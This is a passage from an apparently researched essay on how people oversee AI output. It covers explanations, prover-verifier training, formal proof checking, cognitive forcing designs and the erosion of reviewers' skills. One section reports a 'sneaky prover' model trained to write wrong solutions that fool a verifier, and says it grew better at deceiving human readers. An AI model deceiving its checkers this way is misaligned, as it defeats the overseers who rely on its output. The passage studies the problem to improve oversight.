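| None | 72.8% | 35.5% | 83% |
| Of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 57% |
| Of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 55% |

None of the differences in how people used the verdicts was statistically significant, so the explanations didn't clearly help people find the errors or mislead them. They did save effort, because people who had them opened less of the evidence. That may have been harmless here because the explanations quoted or summarised the evidence, and people could open the original with one click. Some participants checked the explanation against the document and noticed an error in the AI's logic when the two didn't match. If the evidence were harder to reach, people might not look at it at all.

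Theta's sources were links to other websites, and 189 of its 308 users never clicked on one. When Theta gave a wrong answer, users reached the right one 37% of the time if they clicked on its sources, compared with 24% if they had sources but didn't click. People who click may be more careful to begin with, so the links may not explain the whole difference.

Checking can therefore be cheap and still not happen. The lawyers with the invented cases could have looked each one up in minutes. A citation is about as checkable as an explanation gets, but it protects nobody who takes its presence as proof. (Another approach is to make people think before they see the AI's answer.)

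### Training models to be easy to check

Most of these experiments used whatever explanations the models happened to write. Developers can also train a model to write ones that are easier to check. The best-known method is the prover-verifier game, which Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) adapted to language models in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. It has three players:

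- The verifier, a small model, learns to predict whether a solution is correct.
- The helpful prover learns to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts.
- The sneaky prover learns to write incorrect solutions that the verifier accepts.

The researchers train the players in repeated rounds. The sneaky prover searches for whatever fools the verifier, such as a confident tone, so that the verifier learns not to rely on it. The helpful prover then has to convince a stricter verifier that is much less capable than the prover. The researchers hope that if a weak model can check a solution, people can check it too.

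During training, the helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier became harder to fool. As training went on, people with limited time to check solutions judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and the sneaky prover's less accurately.

Kirchner and colleagues take the first of those results as evidence that the training makes solutions more legible to people. But if most of the helpful prover's solutions were right, both results could arise because the training made everything more convincing, so that people accepted more of the helpful prover's right answers and more of the sneaky prover's wrong ones. A separate score for the helpful prover's wrong solutions would show whether people had become better at catching a well-meaning model's mistakes, which matters most to an overseer. The training also carries a risk, since the same process produced a sneaky prover that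 was increasingly good at deceiving human readers.

Training for checkability can also lower a model's accuracy, an effect known as the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) avoids it by dividing the work between two models. One solves the problem and stays fixed, while the other, the translator, learns to rewrite the solution in a form that a verifier can check. In the experiments, solutions became easier to follow with no loss of accuracy, but the paper leaves measurements with human readers to future work. The translator's hardest task is to rewrite a wrong solution so that the mistake remains and is easier to see. Zhu and colleagues didn't achieve that by simply asking a model to restyle explanations, so any benefit would have to come from the translator's training.

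These methods assume that checking is easier than solving for models too. *Hard2Verify* (2025) tested three models on difficult mathematics by having them check their own solutions step by step. The share of steps they judged correctly was consistently higher than the share they had written correctly. But a model that wrote 70% of its steps correctly would also judge 70% correctly if it approved every one. Scoring higher than that shows that the models caught some of their own errors, but not how many they missed.

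Mathematics allows a stronger kind of check. AI systems now produce long proofs that solve problems open for decades, and non-experts are unlikely to be able to follow them. If a proof is written in the language Lean, a computer can confirm every step, so nobody has to follow it. The overseer only needs to check that the statement proved is the one they care about.

Most explanations can't be written as formal proofs, but formal proofs can help train models to check proofs written in ordinary language. *LeanPRM* (2026) uses Lean to determine which steps are correct in 10,634 ordinary-language proofs, then trains verifiers on the results. The training improved verifiers at every size tested, from 0.6 to 8 billion weights. Unlike Lean, these verifiers can be wrong, so an overseer who uses one still has to decide whether to believe an AI. But when a verifier flags a particular step, the overseer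 can check that step instead of the whole proof.

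## Does it help overseers to write explanations of their own?

The education findings are about the person who explains, but with most AI systems, the AI explains and the person reads. A hospital could ask physicians to write down their own diagnosis and reasons before opening Dr. CaBot's page, or to explain why they agreed after reading it.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

Trying and failing to explain a zipper, as in Lombrozo's example, exposes what Rozenblit and Keil in 2002 called the illusion of explanatory depth, the belief that one understands how something works better than one does. Gaviria and Corredor (2024), in *Understanding, fast and shallow*, set out the procedure:

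1. People learned to rate understanding on a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as a can opener or a zipper.
3. They wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of them worked.
4. They answered a question that required understanding the mechanism, then read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding again.

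People rated their understanding about half a standard deviation lower after explaining than before. They overestimated their understanding more for mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. Expertise doesn't remove this overconfidence. In later work, graduates overestimated how well they could explain topics from their own field, such as the laws of thermodynamics, but not how well they could explain everyday topics. This is a concern for oversight because professionals usually review AI output in their own field.

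Having an AI at hand may make the illusion of understanding worse. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people partly mistake what they can easily look up for what they know, and that this problem will grow as answers become easier to get. If so, a physician with a clear explanation on the screen could feel that they understand the case until they are asked to explain it without looking.

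But the drop in ratings is less specific than it looks. Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, had people rate six things, explain one of them, and rate all six again. A comparison group copied out a description of a bedroom instead of explaining anything. These are the average drops on the seven-point scale in the two experiments with a comparison group:

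| | Thing explained | Things not explained | After copying text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six devices | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Devices, natural events and economic policies | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.15 |

People who explained how a zipper works also became less sure that they understood speedometers. Part of the drop came from rating the same things twice, since copying text also lowered ratings. Explaining seems to make people more modest about their understanding in general, but there is little sign here that it helps them find what they have misunderstood.

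General modesty could even make someone a worse overseer. In earlier work by the same laboratory, people who had failed to explain something, even something unrelated, moved their opinions on economic issues further towards the views of professional economists than towards those of the public. That shift is sensible when the experts are right, but a physician who feels ignorant and regards the AI as the expert may defer to it more.

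### Explaining how and explaining why

For a while, explaining seemed like it could also change people's minds. *Political extremism is supported by an illusion of understanding* (Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues, 2013) reported that people became more moderate about a policy after explaining in detail how it would work, but not after listing reasons for their position.

The claim has not held up. *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation* (Crawford and Ruscio, 2021) reports three preregistered replications, with 306, 405 and 343 participants. People again reported understanding the policies less well after explaining them, but their positions were no more moderate. FORRT's replication record for the 2013 paper lists one other attempt, by Walker and colleagues (2023), which also failed. According to FORRT, people who explained the policy in that study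 held more extreme positions.

Crawford and Ruscio confirmed an older finding that people who justify a belief come to hold it more strongly. Overseers who have to answer "Why did you approve this?" on a form are justifying their decision, so a physician who has already accepted an AI's diagnosis may become surer of it by defending it. Asking the physician how the proposed disease would produce each of the patient's symptoms is probably safer, because the physician might then notice a symptom it doesn't account for. This is an extrapolation from political opinions, though, since nobody in these studies was checking an AI's answer.

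### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Another approach, which psychologists call cognitive forcing, is to make people think before they can rely on the AI. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces it to medicine and aviation, where examples include checklists, pauses during diagnosis, and a requirement to propose an alternative diagnosis before accepting the first.

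*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this on 199 people recruited online. Each person saw photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements and gave figures for the carbohydrates saved and the similarity in flavour. For a quarter of the meals, it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing something else.

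Some people saw the suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had one of three forcing designs. They made their own choice first and could then revise it, or waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or saw it only if they clicked a button. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the researchers combined them:

| | No AI | Explanation shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
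| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of the AI's mistakes that people corrected. But on the meals the AI got wrong, these people still did far worse than people with no AI, about half of whom found the right ingredient by looking at the photograph.

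Accuracy across all the meals hardly changed, and Zhu and colleagues cite the experiment among those where an intervention reduced overreliance without improving appropriate reliance. But the figures suggest that people became somewhat better at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, as well as more sceptical. The AI was right about three-quarters of the meals, so people must have found the right ingredient in roughly 72% of those cases when they saw the explanation immediately, and 67% with forcing. Subtracting the share of wrong suggestions they followed gives a difference of about 8 points without forcing and 19 with it. These are rough estimates from rounded averages.

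People rated the forcing designs as more complex, at 2.95 on a five-point scale compared with 2.64. They also trusted these designs a little less and were less keen to use them, though those differences could be due to chance. In general, people did best on the cases the AI got wrong when they trusted and liked the system least. That is a problem for a developer with a product to sell, but it may not be one for an overseer, since a system that is wrong a quarter of the time doesn't deserve much trust.

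The researchers also worried that forcing mainly helps people who enjoy thinking hard. On the full task, which included choosing the best replacement, those people improved from 2% to 11% when the AI was wrong, while the others showed no clear improvement. But both groups improved by about 20 points at finding the right ingredient. The people who enjoyed thinking had also overrelied on the AI more to begin with, following its wrong suggestions 77% of the time, compared with 50% for the others.

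### Questions in place of explanations

An AI can also prompt people to reason by asking questions. For example, it might ask whether a patient could have recovered without a drug, instead of stating that the recovery doesn't prove the drug works. Danry and colleagues (2023) compared the two approaches with 210 people who judged whether statements were logically valid. According to the MIT Media Lab, people were better at recognising flawed statements when the AI phrased its explanation as a question than when it gave an ordinary explanation or no feedback. They also became more interested in checking information against other sources.

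*Engaging with AI* (2025) similarly found that people were more likely to follow the AI's right suggestions, and less likely to follow its wrong ones, after it asked them questions. The AI's detailed reasoning hardly changed how people relied on it, although they found the reasoning helpful. Even with questions, people tended to follow the AI when it was wrong.

One weakness is that the AI chooses the questions. A good question directs people to the weak point in an argument, but a model that has misread a patient's record without noticing has no reason to ask whether it read the record correctly. Microsoft's *AI-framed questioning*, which recommends the method to designers, warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and tells designers to test them with the system's users.

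### Having to write the reasons down

None of the forcing designs in the meal experiment required people to write down their reasons. People who chose an ingredient first never had to defend their choice. The experiment therefore can't show whether writing an explanation would add anything to deciding first.

The education research is only partly encouraging. Students often gain from justifying their choices, but those who wrote about endocarditis mostly summarised the text. A busy reviewer could easily do the same, filling in the form by paraphrasing the AI's reasons.

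The reviewer could also have an AI write the explanation. Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran into this problem while preparing an experiment on programmers for *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. In their first pilot, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, about 25% still did, despite stricter warnings. The researchers solved the problem only by switching recruitment platforms and recording participants' screens. An employer who requires written justifications should probably expect some of them to come from a chatbot, perhaps the one under review.

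One advantage of a written reason over a silent decision is that a colleague can read it. If a physician writes that a normal scan rules out a heart valve infection, a specialist can point out that it doesn't always. A nurse gets the same benefit from teach-back, where patients explain instructions in their own words. The benefit depends on someone having the knowledge and time to read what overseers write.

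A direct test would randomly assign reviewers to see the AI's answer immediately, to decide on their own answer before seeing it, or to decide and write down their reasons before seeing it. All three groups would judge the same mix of right and wrong AI answers, and researchers would compare how many of each they accepted. The difference between the second and third groups would measure the effect of writing down reasons.

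### What the extra effort costs

The meal experiment gives a rough idea of when forcing pays. Compared with showing the explanation immediately, it led people to correct about 19 more of every 100 wrong suggestions and to miss about 5 more of every 100 right ones. If an AI is wrong in a share e of cases, the change in overall accuracy is

0.19e − 0.05(1 − e)

This is positive only when e is above about 21%. At the experiment's 25%, it gives the one-point improvement in the table. If the AI were wrong in only 5% of cases and people behaved the same way, forcing would correct about one more mistake per 100 cases but lose nearly five right answers. It would then be worthwhile only if missing a mistake did about five times as much harm as overruling a right answer. That might often be true in medicine, particularly if a physician who doubts a right answer merely orders another test.

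These designs also take time. A 30-second wait adds 50 minutes to every 100 cases, and writing for three minutes adds five hours. Since the three forcing designs did about equally well, it makes sense to try a quick one before requiring a written explanation. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using the most effective designs only for the small fraction of cases where they are likely to improve the decision, taking into account how uncertain the AI is.

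All these figures come from online workers judging photographs of food. The researchers chose that task because judges and clinicians are hard and expensive to recruit. They expect the result to generalise, since experts also rely on mental shortcuts. But experts' shortcuts are often good, so a radiologist who has to decide first might catch more of an AI's errors than these participants did. A radiologist might also be more reluctant to abandon a first impression after recording it. Finding out which effect is larger would require a trial in which radiologists review scans at their usual pace.

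### What overseers stop learning

A person who lets an AI do the work may never acquire the skill needed to check it, and counting the effort per case leaves this out. Ibrahim and colleagues accept that losing a skill can be harmless, as when calculators made people slower at mental arithmetic, because calculators are reliable, the skill is narrow and the stakes are usually low. That reasoning doesn't apply to an overseer's skills, because people need overseers where the AI is sometimes wrong and its mistakes matter.

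Shen and Tamkin, at Anthropic, tested this on 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two short tasks using Trio. Half could use a chat assistant running GPT-4o, which could write the complete solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on the library's concepts, reading code and finding bugs.

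According to Anthropic, the programmers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and those without it averaged 67%. (The paper's figure of 4.15 points out of 27 would be a difference of about 15 percentage points, not 17.) The gap was largest on questions about finding bugs, the skill that someone reviewing AI-written code needs most. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them by themselves. The programmers with AI finished only about two minutes sooner on average, which could have been chance, although all of them completed the second task and four of those without AI did not.

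The average conceals large differences in how people used the assistant:

| Use of the AI | People | Average minutes | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Started with questions, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly debug or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
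| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

People who used the AI to understand the library did about as well on the quiz as those who had no AI, or better. Asking only about concepts took just two and a half minutes longer than having the AI write everything. But these groups were tiny, and people chose how to use the assistant, so the two who scored 86% may have been more curious or capable than the rest.

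Asking for explanations wasn't enough either. Of the 25 people with AI whose screens the researchers could analyse, 21 asked for at least one, and the group still did worse on average. Those who asked only about concepts also wrote their own code and fixed their own errors, so the explanations may have helped because people had to apply them. Nobody had to write an explanation, so the study doesn't show whether a programmer who delegated the code and then explained it line by line would have learned as much as one who wrote it.

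The quiz came immediately after the tasks, so the experiment can't show how much either group would remember a month later. It also tested people learning something new, and the harm may be smaller for experienced reviewers. In the title of their study of school mathematics, *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) likewise tie the harm to how the AI is set up.

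Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, points out that nobody can yet tell whether AI is eroding skills across the population. Companies' usage records show which tasks people do with AI, but not whether they could do those tasks without it. Controlled experiments measure that, but only for narrow groups, and the results vary widely with how the AI interacts with people. Fan proposes linking consenting users' records to independent tests of their ability, while varying whether the AI gives them answers, hints, feedback or an evaluation of their work. The same design would suit professional overseers, who could be tested on finding planted errors without the AI's help.
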